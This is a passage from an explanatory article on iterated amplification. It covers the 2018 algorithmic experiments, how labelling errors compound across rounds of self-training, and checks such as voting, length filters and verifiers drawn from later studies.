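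Malkin cites a proof that such a method finds the correct distances in finite time from any non-negative starting estimates, with very few assumptions about the order of the updates. The routers must keep exchanging and updating their estimates, and the network must not change in the meantime. This kind of splitting can therefore work even when the initial answers are bad.

The proof doesn't cover X, however. A router keeps an exact table for one network and repeatedly corrects it. X uses a single set of weights for a constant stream of new graphs, so an adjustment that fixes one answer can make another wrong. The routing result makes it plausible that H's procedure leads toward correct labels, but only an experiment can show whether a neural network will learn to produce them.

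Two routers that have lost their connection to a destination can each treat the other as still having a route, and their recorded distances then climb step by step. Engineers call this counting to infinity. RIP therefore allows routes of at most 15 steps and treats anything longer as unreachable. Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia describes this limit as a tradeoff, since it has to be larger than any real route but a larger limit makes the counting take longer.

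H's distance procedure has the same weakness, and it sets no limit on the distances it returns. If *x* cannot reach *y*, every numerical label is one more than X's answer for some neighbor, so the labels can keep increasing. H could return "?" for any distance above 64, because no shortest route or cycle in a graph of 64 vertices is longer than that. Christiano and colleagues say they drew their graphs at random from all valid ones, but they don't say whether every vertex in a valid graph can reach every other.

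### Splitting a path in the middle

A path can also be split near its midpoint, much as permutation powering halves its exponents. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in reinforcement learning to estimate, from recorded movements, how many steps a robot needs to get from one state to another. The distance from *s* to *g* is at most the distance from *s* to any state *w* plus the distance from *w* to *g*, and the two are equal when *w* is on a shortest path. So the smallest such sum over all *w* gives the distance.

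The midpoint rule can be much faster than adding one edge at a time. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) proved in *GTRL* that, if every action has a predictable result, the rule finds all the shortest distances in a number of rounds equal to the base-2 logarithm of the longest one, rounded up. If the longest distance is 63, the midpoint rule takes 6 rounds, while a rule that adds one edge per round takes 62. OpenAI gave "combining two paths to form a longer path" as an example of the small steps in its tasks, which sounds more like the midpoint rule than the rule in its paper. The midpoint rule would not have helped much on the 2018 graphs, though. With two edges leaving each vertex, a path can reach as many as 62 other vertices within five steps, so most distances were probably short.

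The midpoint is hard to choose because any vertex might be the right one and no lookup can confirm it. Park and colleagues warn that a program that uses a learned model's estimates to pick the best of many candidates tends to pick one whose estimate is too optimistic. Two earlier remedies failed completely on most of their simulated robot tasks. Their method considers only midpoints that lie on a recorded route between the two states. H's comparison also favors a vertex whose distance X underestimates, but H chooses between only two candidates at a time and has checked that both are real neighbors.

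The midpoint rule is also more sensitive to bad initial estimates. Park and colleagues note that it converges if these estimates are pessimistic, which in their setup means treating every pair of states as unreachable until the program finds a route. An estimate that is too short may never be corrected, because the rule allows *s* itself as the midpoint, at distance 0 from *s*, so the smallest sum can never be larger than the current estimate. H's rule avoids this problem because it always adds the length of a real edge.

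## What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from labels it helped to make. On each of the five tasks, they trained one copy of a transformer by iterated amplification and another, the supervised baseline, on ground-truth labels. The baseline shows roughly what the network can do when every label is right, so any shortfall in the amplified copy comes from training without ground-truth labels.

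### One network, two sources of labels

Each input is a set of 8 to 128 facts, such as the edges of a graph. The network turns each fact into a list of 512 numbers, and each of its nine layers has eight attention mechanisms running in parallel. The dimensions in the paper imply that these layers have about 28 million weights in total. That is small by current standards, since the smallest language model that Shin and colleagues used in 2026 has about 2 billion. Each training run used between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts.

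Christiano and colleagues copied most of the design from the original transformer and chose the learning rate in early experiments with supervised learning, the method they compared with amplification. If using the same settings for amplification biased the comparison, it probably did so against amplification.

A third of the test problems had size 8, a third had size 64, and the rest were spread evenly between the two. For most tasks, size means the number of elements, vertices or definitions. Including small problems makes progress measurable from the start of training, when the curriculum has reached only the smallest sizes. It also reduces how much failures on the largest problems lower the score. A model that solved 90% of the size-64 problems and all the others would still score almost 97%. Christiano and colleagues say that the curves look essentially the same when they test on the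 largest size reached so far, so a big failure on the harder problems is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

### Accuracy and computation

On all five tasks, the model trained by amplification reached about the same accuracy as the supervised baseline, with at most a modest slowdown in training. OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. Surpassing it would have been odd, since the best labels amplification can produce are the ones the baseline was already trained on.

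The size of any gap between amplification and the baseline is hard to determine, because the paper presents its results as learning curves, without a table of final accuracies, and does not state how many training runs each curve represents. The curves show that amplification did not collapse or stall far below the baseline, but a difference of a percentage point or two could be real or just noise.

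Amplification also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the program must make the labels as well as learn from them. Making one label takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H', the network that imitates the decomposer. Because the program uses each label about ten times, making a label takes about as much computation as learning from it. Christiano and colleagues ran the labelling on a parallel worker, so both kinds of training took the same wall-clock time.

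### What the decomposer had to supply

Doubling the computation is a small price if the alternative is asking an expert for every label. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples to learn these tasks. Amplification needed far fewer calls to H, the hand-written program that stood in for the expert:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
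| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

A person answering one request per minute, eight hours a day, would need 50 days to handle the 24,000 calls for shortest path. Ten million labels, the low end of what supervised learning needed, would take 57 years.

H saves work because it only has to provide examples for training H', which then labels X's training data in H's place. Christiano and colleagues expect the same pattern in real tasks, since splitting a problem with X's help is easier than solving it without X. They also expect real tasks to require many more examples, because imitating a person might take a high-quality language model, whereas imitating H took a small network and at most 24,000 examples of a perfectly consistent rule.

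Only the two tasks at the bottom of the table require H to ask X which way to go. They also have more kinds of question and longer procedures, so H' had more to learn. The counts show how many calls the program collected during training, and the paper does not test whether fewer would have been enough.

The table also leaves out the lookups. Every label for a distance in the shortest-path task involves at least one, such as checking whether an edge runs from *x* to *y*, and the training program always gave the correct answer. Over a full run, that adds up to millions of correct answers from outside X. They took no human work here because each one is already in the input, and the program only has to search the list of edges. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, the smallest question is whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. Somebody has to judge that, and those judgments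 would need to be counted too, at least until a model had learned to make them.

### Accuracy at each depth

Permutation powering has separate accuracy curves for five groups of powers. X lags behind the amplified system it imitates, and each group lags behind the group of lower powers before it. The amplified system's curve for squares and cubes also shows how well H' imitates H. The system can answer these questions with lookups alone, so X's mistakes cannot affect its answers, and its accuracy could approach 100% only if H' had learned to imitate H almost perfectly on this group.

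The gap between one group and the next shrinks as X becomes more reliable. A label for powers 4 to 7 needs two correct replies from X. If X gets 95% of its replies right and its errors are independent, about 90% of the labels will be correct. If X gets 99% right, about 98% of the labels will be correct.

The curves have a sawtooth shape because they show accuracy on the largest permutations reached so far. Accuracy drops whenever the curriculum moves to a larger size, then recovers as X adapts. The drops are not a sign that label errors are compounding. The main results don't have them because their test set keeps the same mix of sizes throughout.

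With only five groups, an error in the labels for squares has just four chances to pass upward before it reaches the top. Other tasks were shallow too. A wildcard pattern has at most six wildcards, the trees in union find had eight vertices on average, and most distances in the random graphs were probably short. So the experiments tested whether labels stay accurate over a handful of levels, and a method that loses very little accuracy over five levels might still lose a lot over fifty.

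### Simplifications

Christiano and colleagues list four ways they simplified the experiments: a program splits the questions instead of a person, another program can compute the right answers, the model being trained (X) learns from labels instead of a reward, and the training questions include every sub-question.

Most importantly, the experiments used a program, H, instead of a person to split the questions. This made the experiments faster, as the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, points out in its summary of the paper. But it also removed the person, who is the hardest part of the method to predict. Unlike a person, H doesn't tire or misread replies, and it handles every question of the same kind in the same way. OpenAI said it planned to use people later and had not done so yet because they introduce complications.

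Evans and colleagues point to another limit. Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task, and each problem splits into smaller problems of the same kind. For example, a shortest-path question leads to more shortest-path questions. A question about transit designs would lead to questions about construction costs, passenger numbers and interest rates, and a single model would have to learn to answer all of them. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed experiments in which one model learns many kinds of splits.

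The tests also stopped at the largest size used in training. Going further would have required a change to the input format, which represents each vertex as a pair of letters from *a* to *h* and so allows only 64 vertices. The test problems were new, which rules out simple memorization, but the results don't show whether the network learned a general method for shortest paths or one that works only up to 64 vertices.

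### Splits that help only a little

Christiano and colleagues argue that the method could also work on less tidy tasks, because splitting a question only has to help in answering it. In their transit example, copies of X estimate what each design would cost to build and maintain, which groups of passengers it would serve badly, and how often it would break down. A final copy then compares the designs using those estimates, and should do better than a copy without them.

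"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" argues that coordinating copies of the learner X should be easier than managing a team of people. Each copy is trained only to answer the question it receives, so there are no office politics or conflicting preferences. Human organizations have those problems and still often outperform individuals.

The five tasks hardly test this argument. In permutation powering, wildcard search and sequential assignments, correct replies always produce a correct label, so these splits are far from weak. The closest thing to a weak split is the shortest path rule that compares two candidates for the first vertex and keeps the better one. A single comparison may improve X's current answer only slightly, but X still learned the task. That is some evidence for the argument, though the comparison relies on graph distances, which are either right or wrong.

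It is much less clear what "better" means for transit systems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if an external measure of quality existed, a person wouldn't need to propose the split, because an AI could search for whatever predicted best. Without such a measure, nobody can check from outside that ten copies of X did 10% better than one. The researchers could check this at any time on the algorithmic tasks, but they would not be able to on the tasks where the method is supposed to be useful.

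### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Christiano and Shlegeris released their code with a warning not to expect it to run. They did not intend it for reproducing the results and did not plan to maintain it. William Saunders later modified the code, and *Usable implementation of IDA available* also modifies it, providing a version that runs almost out of the box. In that version, a very small network gets close to 100% on easy permutation-powering problems after about 4,000 training steps. This confirms that other people can get the training loop to work, but only for one task and at a much smaller scale. The adapted code was also used to study what happens when the decomposer makes mistakes.

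No one appears to have published a rerun of all five tasks, so the figures for accuracy, computation and decomposer calls still come from a single team. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method.

In the closest recent work, Shin and colleagues treat the 2018 paper as a conceptual precedent and do not repeat its experiments. Their three algorithmic tasks are finding a route through a grid, adding numbers, and finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Their models also start with more help because they first train on correct answers to small problems, such as sums of numbers with three to seven digits.

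Christiano and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs without the true answers, while Shin and colleagues tested whether splitting problems works better than having the model label the harder ones directly. In the grid and addition tasks, a model trained on its own direct answers made little or no progress. Training on answers combined from subproblems extended the range of problems the model could solve reliably in all three tasks. The general idea has held up in independent experiments, but none has comparably tested Christiano and colleagues' finding that the method performs close to supervised learning.

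## How errors spread between rounds of training and what holds them back

The 2018 experiments used only a few levels of decomposition, and the small loss of accuracy at each level did no visible harm. Over many more levels, the outcome depends on how many sub-answers go into each label, how often those sub-answers are wrong, and whether the learner copies the wrong labels or smooths them out.

### How fast errors can compound

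Suppose a label needs *m* sub-answers, all of them must be right, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The label is then right with probability (1 − ε)^*m*:

| Error rate of each sub-answer | 2 sub-answers | 3 sub-answers | 10 sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 35% |

Now suppose the learner copies its labels perfectly, mistakes included. The error rate of the labels at one level becomes the error rate of the sub-answers at the next. With two sub-answers per label, it roughly doubles each time while it is small:

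| Levels above the lowest | Accuracy if the lowest level is 99% right | Accuracy if the lowest level is 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 85% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 53% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 8% | 77.4% |

Permutation powering has four levels above squares and cubes. Christiano and colleagues got results close to those of supervised learning, so X must have made very few mistakes on the low powers or not copied some of the mistakes it did make.

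Addition on paper needs only one sub-answer per label, the sum of the numbers without their last column, so errors accumulate instead of doubling. If each round spoils 1% of the answers that are still right, 80% are right after 22 rounds and 61% after 50. Real losses can be about this large. When Shin and colleagues trained a model to find a route through a grid, 99.1% of the combined labels were correct in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, a loss of about half a percentage point per round.

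The formula is only a guide. Some labels are correct despite a wrong sub-answer, as when H compares two distances and only their order matters. Others are wrong even though every sub-answer is right, because the rule for combining them is faulty. Errors also tend to cluster, since some problems are harder than others. If X fails on 5% of the permutations and is always right on the rest, both replies behind a label are right or wrong together, and 95% of the labels are correct instead of 90%. Clustering makes more labels correct in this case, but it also makes voting less useful.

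### Copying errors or averaging them out

A network that trains on millions of examples has to find patterns in them, and random mistakes have no pattern. Suppose 80% of the labels for a set of long sums are random numbers of the right length. At a typical digit position, the correct digit appears in the 20% of labels that are right and in about a tenth of the others, or about 28% of all labels. Each wrong digit appears in only about 8% of them. A network that learns these frequencies and outputs the most common digit will be right, even though most of its labels were wrong.

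The result is different if 60% of the labels are wrong in the same way, for example if they all lack their last digit. The shortened answer is then the most common one, so the network will learn to shorten its answers. A model's own mistakes are more likely to share a pattern like this, because the same network produced them all.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out the balance between these effects for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model trains on noisy labels, and each later one trains on its predecessor's predictions for fresh inputs. A later model with fewer examples than weights can't fully recover its predecessor's weights, so each round loses some of the original noise and some of the real signal.

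In one case that they solved exactly, the share of the signal that remains after *t* rounds of self-training is

(*s* / (*s* + τ))^(*t* + 1)

Here *s* measures how strongly the inputs vary in the direction that carries the signal, and τ is the number of weights per example, minus 1. The squared error due to the original noise shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ per round. If *s* is 25 and there are two weights per example, each round halves this error while the model loses only about 4% of its signal. Total error can therefore fall at first. But after ten rounds, almost no noise is left to remove and only 65% of the signal remains. Further rounds increase the total error, so stopping early gives the best results.

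If each model instead has at least as many examples as weights, it reproduces its predecessor exactly, including its mistakes. The problems in this theory don't get harder from one round to the next, so its numerical results don't apply to algorithmic tasks, but it does show why the same loop can improve a model for a while and then ruin it.

The rest of the training data also affects how errors spread. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves, again for a simple linear model, that the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when each round uses only freshly generated data. It contrasts this with training on all the data so far, where the error levels off. Iterated amplification discards its old labels, but its lookups bring correct facts into every round.

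### Addition from 6 digits to 29

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, called the growth of small labelling mistakes from round to round "error avalanching". In earlier attempts to train language models on their own output, improvement stalled after a few rounds at most. With their method, SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning), it continued for 22 rounds.

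The starting model was ByT5, a language model with 582 million parameters that reads text character by character. Even when shown ten solved examples, it got only about 4% of single-digit sums right. A script then supplied two kinds of labelled examples. In fast addition, the model writes the whole answer at once. In slow addition, it does one step of pencil-and-paper addition, writing one digit of the answer and the shorter problem that remains.

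After training on sums of up to 6 digits, the model could do the slow step almost perfectly on 7-digit sums, but its fast addition was still poor at lengths it had not seen. Zhang and Parkes gave it no more labelled examples after this point. The slow step now served as the decomposer and fast addition as the learner, both within the same network.

The model generated new examples of the slow step directly, since it was already reliable at them. For fast addition, Zhang and Parkes used a procedure they call simplify-then-guess. Given a 7-digit sum, the model does one slow step and then guesses the answer to the remaining 6-digit sum directly. It does another slow step, guesses the answer to the remaining 5-digit sum, and repeats this until it has made five guesses. Each guess, combined with the digits already recorded, gives a complete answer, and the most common answer becomes the label.

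If the model instead simplified all the way down to single digits, one mistake anywhere would make the label wrong. With five guesses, a mistake in the fourth step spoils only the last two, and the first three can still form a correct majority. The guesses are not independent, because all five depend on the first slow step, and a mistake there spoils them all. If they were independent and each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

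A second check uses the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The model solves both versions by simplify-then-guess, and the program discards the problem if the answers differ. The program also checks slow steps by finishing each version with fast addition and comparing the results. This check removes many mistakes that depend on the order of the numbers, but it would miss a consistent error that affects both versions equally, such as always dropping the final carry.

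Before moving on to longer numbers, the model also had to get 100% of the slow steps and at least 75% of the fast sums right, on 128 test problems of each kind. Zhang and Parkes could accept a lower score on fast addition because the checks catch its errors more easily than errors in the slow step.

In the main run, the model completed the rounds for 7 to 28 digits and failed to complete the one for 29. The final version could still add 29-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps, as this test on 100 sums per length shows:

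| Digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–29 | 98–100% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 31 | 79% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 33 | 26% |
| 34 | 2% |
| 35 or more | 0% |

Accuracy was still 98% after 22 rounds. If errors simply accumulated, each round spoiled at most about 0.1% of the answers, so the checks worked well for a long time. However, the model did not learn a rule that works for numbers of any length. On 30-digit sums, its accuracy depended little on the number of carries, which suggests that it wasn't just getting the easy sums right.

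Other runs gave similar results. A model with 300 million parameters needed labelled sums of up to 8 digits and then reached 24 digits. A second run of the larger model started from 5 digits and reached 21 digits. The contribution of the five guesses is less clear. With the *a* + *b* check, the larger model did about as well using plain step-by-step simplification as it did using simplify-then-guess, and sometimes better. Zhang and Parkes speculate that mistakes in plain simplification are less alike in the two versions of a problem, so comparing the versions exposes more of them.

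### Labelling longer problems without splitting them

A model can also label harder problems without splitting them. A network trained on sums of up to 16 digits may get most 17-digit sums right, and its answers can serve as labels for the next round. This relies on length generalization, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits of this approach.

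Most of the models were small transformers with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch. Each round added 50,000 slightly harder problems, labelled with the model's own answers. The original correct examples stayed in the training data, along with all the earlier self-labelled ones.

| Task | Correct labels up to | Result without a filter | Result with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
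| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Perfect beyond 120 characters | Not needed |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | Collapse within 10 rounds | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 digits | Nearly perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path in a tree maze | 9 steps | Collapse | Success up to 30 steps |

Digit order makes a large difference in addition. If the model writes the last digit first, each new digit depends only on one column and a carry. In the usual left-to-right order, even the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. The model then has to work out every carry before it writes anything, so it makes more mistakes at new lengths and the loop needs a filter.

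Lee and colleagues succeeded with reversed addition, whereas Shin and colleagues' models made little or no progress in addition when trained on their own direct answers. Lee and colleagues probably benefited from writing the digits in reverse and adding only one digit per round. They warn that problems too far beyond the model's current range produce bad labels and can ruin the training in later rounds.

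The model can safely take larger steps in difficulty as training proceeds. After many rounds of reversed addition, it could handle several extra digits with over 99% accuracy, so Lee and colleagues increased the step size. In multiplication, this meant that going from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 digits took 19 rounds instead of 41. But they chose the steps by measuring accuracy on a test set with true answers, which would not be available in a real application.

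In some tasks, problem length can increase by even more each round. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) combines a theorem with experiments in which the model repeatedly doubles the length of the problems it labels. On one type of task, ordinary training extends the solvable length by only a constant factor, but after several rounds of doubling, the model performed as well as it did on an easier type. The model writes out its reasoning, which makes each step of a long problem similar to the steps of a short one.

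### Filtering by length and by vote

When models go wrong on problems longer than those they trained on, their answers are often too short. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the longest in its batch and discarded it if it was shorter by more than a set threshold. For addition in the usual order, a threshold of two was enough for the model to improve steadily over 60 rounds instead of collapsing within 10. For multiplication, the filter removed answers more than 10 symbols shorter than the longest. Most of these had skipped an intermediate step.

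A length filter can't catch a wrong answer of the right length. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues also trained five models from different random starting points and kept a label only if at least four of them agreed. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the models averaged only 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the labels that passed the vote were correct. Voting worked better than the length filter, and combining the two gave nearly perfect results on 6-by-6-digit problems after seven rounds.

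The vote raises accuracy by discarding problems on which too few models agree. If each of the five models had been right on an independent, random 31% of problems, at least four would have agreed on the right answer only about 3% of the time. Actual agreement may be more common because the models tend to succeed on the same easy problems, but the remaining labels may therefore underrepresent hard problems.

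Lee and colleagues checked for a related problem in models trained on addition. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so average accuracy on those sums would hardly reveal a weakness in handling them. After training on self-labelled sums of up to 19 digits, the model that wrote digits in reverse remained almost perfect on 20-digit sums with as many as 20 carries in a row, while the model that wrote them in the usual order fell to 80%.

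Training five models takes more compute than training one, so Lee and colleagues tested versions that use less. Giving a single model five times as many of its own labels made the results worse. Training all five on one shared set of labels worked less well on harder problems than letting each generate its own, presumably because models trained on the same data learn to make the same mistakes. Starting all five from the same initial model made little difference, as long as their later data differed.

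It is more common to vote among several solutions sampled from one model. *Better, Faster* (2026) did this with language models on reasoning problems, using the most common answer in place of the true one. The results were slightly worse than with true answers, but the average gain was still 6.14%. One model's samples can differ enough for a vote to help, at least when the model is usually right.

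### Shortest paths in tree mazes

The maze task is the closest of these experiments to the 2018 shortest-path task, but its structure is easier. Each maze is a tree, so any two points are connected by exactly one route that doesn't repeat a point. The model reads a shuffled list of each point's neighbors and must write out the whole route. In the 2018 graphs, edges ran one way, several routes could lead to the same place, and the model gave only the distance or the first step.

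Lee and colleagues trained models on 5 million correct examples with routes of up to 9 steps in mazes of 30 points, then added one step per round. Without a filter, the labels got worse each round until the process collapsed. When they kept only the routes on which three separately trained models agreed, the models reached routes of 30 steps.

The longest routes are easier than they sound, because a route of 29 steps passes through all 30 points and leaves no side branches where the model could take a wrong turn. The program that Lee and colleagues published builds a 30-step maze by adding a 31st point, which also produces a single line. The model still has to follow a long chain through a shuffled list. In a second experiment, they kept the routes at 9 steps and added three points per round, so the number of possible wrong turns could grow. Voting again kept more than 99.7% of the labels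 correct, while the unfiltered version gradually declined.

A route is also easy to check without knowing the answer. Lee and colleagues tried a verifier, a program that tests whether every move follows a real connection and whether the route ends at the goal. Checking the moves helped much more than checking the end, probably because the question includes the goal, so a model can write it at the end of a broken route. Voting did about as well as the verifier, although it used no information about the maze.

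In the 2018 procedure, H checks that a proposed first vertex is a neighbor of *x*, which tests a single move. Neither this check nor the maze verifier would be enough to guarantee the shortest route in a graph with loops, where a route can use only real edges and reach the goal but still be longer than necessary. In a tree, a valid route that never repeats a point must be the shortest.

Verifiers can also be imperfect. For linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) worked out when filtering with an imperfect verifier improves a model in the short term. This depends on the amount of generated data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it filters. A biased verifier is a particular concern because it can let through the same kind of mistake in every round. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), earlier research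 found that errors inherited from one generation of models can persist in later ones.

Even automatic grading doesn't guarantee steady progress. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes language models that improved and then collapsed while training on programming problems, where a grader checks whether each program is correct. Each stage of training used only 50 problems, so the result may not apply to tasks like addition, where a program can generate unlimited new problems.

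### Errors added on purpose

Lee and colleagues tested how many wrong labels a model can tolerate by corrupting some of the labels for reversed addition and letting training continue for five more rounds. Some corrupted labels were random numbers of the right length. Others imitated the model's real mistakes, which were mostly digits off by one and digits missing near the end.

Accuracy held steady until the share of wrong labels reached a certain level, then fell sharply. The realistic mistakes lowered accuracy more than the random ones, as expected if a network averages out random errors but copies systematic ones. Models also tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5. By round 20 they had trained on many more lengths, which may have made the correct pattern harder to unlearn.

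In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced some of the labels for 19-digit sums with random numbers. The model still performed well when 80% of those labels were random, but much less than 80% of its whole training set was wrong, because it also had correct examples of up to 10 digits and its own labels for 11 to 18 digits. Training on the model's own 19-digit labels gave worse results than training on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy, so the effect of label errors can depend on their source as well as their number.

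Labeling more data doesn't fix the problem. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, then had each model label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums and trained it on its own labels. Larger sets made performance worse for models that started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums. Every run used the same total number of training examples, so models with larger sets saw more distinct mistakes but saw each one fewer times.

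The models also memorized their mistakes. When Lee and colleagues retested the models on sums the models had mislabelled, accuracy on those sums fell further with each round. Yet the same models often later solved longer sums correctly, as if they had learned the wrong labels as isolated exceptions. An avalanche seems to require mistakes common or regular enough to change how the model solves new problems.

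### A decomposer that sometimes fails

The mistakes discussed so far come from the learner, but a human decomposer would also make mistakes, and H', the network that imitates the decomposer, might add more. In 2016, Christiano addressed the general problem that amplification makes a system more capable, but an answer that depends on many calls is also more likely to include a failure. Repeated rounds could push the failure rate toward 100%. His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, combines several copies of a system so that the group fails less often than one copy.

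The simplest version is a majority vote among three copies. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3ε² − 2ε³. Suppose each label needs two sub-answers and the learner copies its labels perfectly. Starting from a 5% error rate, the rate without voting rises to 10% after one level and 19% after two. With a vote of three on each sub-answer, it falls to 1.4% and then to 0.1%. Voting keeps reducing the error rate if it starts below about 20%, but above that, errors grow despite the votes.

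This calculation depends on the copies making different mistakes. Three copies that always give the same answer are no better than one. Voting makes a mostly reliable system more reliable overall, but it also makes systematic mistakes more likely. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question, a majority vote of three will be wrong about 90% of the time.

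It also assumes that correct answers match. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, the chance of choosing the bad one stays at 1%. The comparison of two transit designs could easily be such a case. Christiano therefore proposed that the copies discuss the question, each suggest an answer, and then vote on which suggestions they approve of. This takes time they could have spent on the question itself, and one copy much more capable than the others could sway the result.

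Reliability amplification reduces capability somewhat, so combining it with ordinary amplification must produce a net gain. Suppose one round of ordinary amplification doubles the failure rate and one round of reliability amplification divides it by eight. Then three ordinary rounds can follow each reliability round without an overall loss of reliability. The system makes progress if it gains more capability in those three rounds than it lost in the reliability round. Christiano considered it plausible, but not certain, that a real system could meet this condition. In a system that continues to use recursion, voting at each step can serve the same purpose as reliability amplification.

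A separate reliability step might not always be necessary, because training can remove some errors by itself. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to test this by adding failures to the decomposer in the 2018 code. Richard Möhn, who ran the project with funding from Christiano and a version of the code from William Saunders, also planned to replace supervised learning with reinforcement learning, which may tolerate more errors. If an overseer that gives rewards fails 1% of the time, the average reward for each action changes only slightly, and the learner should still avoid clearly bad actions.

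Möhn's first experiments, which used supervised learning to train a tiny model on easy tasks, produced one encouraging result. The averaged copy of X became more reliable than the combination of H' and X that made its labels. This is the same averaging effect, but here the mistakes come from the decomposer. In the 2018 learning curves, by contrast, X always lagged behind the system that labelled its data. The decomposer in those experiments never failed, so X had fewer random mistakes to average out.

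The evidence is limited. According to Möhn, the other results either confirmed what was already clear or were useless because of mistakes in the setup. Möhn left the field in 2020 before writing the planned paper. The failures in the tests had simple causes. A person who misunderstands one type of question would get it wrong every time, and X would learn the misunderstanding.

### Which checks need knowledge of the task

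Lee and colleagues call both their length filter and their vote unsupervised, because neither uses correct answers. The two still differ in how much someone has to know about the task to use them:

| Check | Required knowledge | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among models | Correct answers must match | Mistakes that most of the models share |
| Length filter | Answers to equally hard problems have similar lengths | Wrong answers of the right length |
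| Compare *a* + *b* with *b* + *a* | The order of the numbers doesn't matter | Mistakes that affect both orders equally |
| Check each move and the end of a route | The rules of the maze and access to its connections | Real routes that are longer than necessary, if the maze has loops |

Voting needs the least knowledge of the task and worked about as well as the verifier in the mazes. It can only detect disagreement, so it depends on the models making different mistakes, which is why training them on separate data helped. A check based on a fact about the task can catch a mistake that every model makes. For example, the move check rejects a route through a wall even if all five models write it, whereas voting would accept it.

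Training also depends on knowing which problems are slightly harder than the current ones. Difficulty can be measured by the number of digits in a sum, or by the number of steps or points in a maze. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable measure for real-world mathematics or language tasks, where a new batch of problems may be far too hard for the model. Voting offers some protection in that case, because models that guess at random seldom agree.

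## When correct sub-answers combine into wrong or incomplete labels

Voting among models and filtering by length are both meant to catch mistakes in the model's own answers. Neither helps if every sub-answer is right but the procedure that combines them is faulty, or if the combined labels never include some of the answers that harder problems require. Shin and colleagues studied both faults, and the more familiar problem of unreliable sub-answers, in small experiments where they could change one thing at a time.

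### Three tasks and their composition rules

For each task, Shin and colleagues supply a way to split harder problems into smaller ones and a composition rule that turns the sub-answers into an answer to the whole problem. In each round, the rule combines the current model's answers into composed labels for harder problems. An optional filter then discards some of these problems based on their structure or the model's answers, but never on the true answers. The model trains on the remaining problems with their composed labels, mixed with problems of the original size.

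A composition rule is valid if correct sub-answers always produce a correct label. Write *f*\*(*x*) for the true answer to a problem *x*, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ for its sub-problems and *A* for the rule. Then *A* is valid if

*A*(*f*\*(*x*₁), ..., *f*\*(*x*ₘ)) = *f*\*(*x*)

| Task | Composition rule | Initial size | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation (find a route to a goal) | Join the routes through single rooms with the moves along the corridors between them | 1 room | 13 rooms after 12 rounds |
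| Addition | Cut both numbers into blocks, add each pair of blocks, and write the block sums side by side | 3–7 digits | 23 digits after 8 rounds |
| Longest run (find the longest stretch of one repeated symbol) | Join two strings and keep the longer of their two runs | 6–10 symbols | 83 symbols after 8 rounds |

The rule for grids is always valid because each corridor opens at only one place in each room, and every route has to pass through that opening. The other two rules sometimes fail.

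Each task had its own transformer with 14.2 million parameters, about half the size of the 2018 network. For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained other copies on direct labels, which the model produced by answering the same harder problems whole. The table shows average accuracy on sizes beyond the initial range, using a filter for composed labels in the last two tasks:

| Task | Before the first round | Direct labels | Composed labels |
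|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% |

It is surprising that direct labels failed in addition, since Lee and colleagues used them to get from 10 digits to 70 in the usual digit order, with a filter that discarded short answers. Shin and colleagues tried that filter, added only one digit per round, and retrained their starting models until they could add eight-digit numbers. With direct labels, the models learned to add nine-digit numbers in the first round but nothing longer in 16 rounds. Most of the labels for ten or more digits were wrong sums of the right length, so the filter kept them. With composed labels, the same starting models reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length and about half the GPU time.

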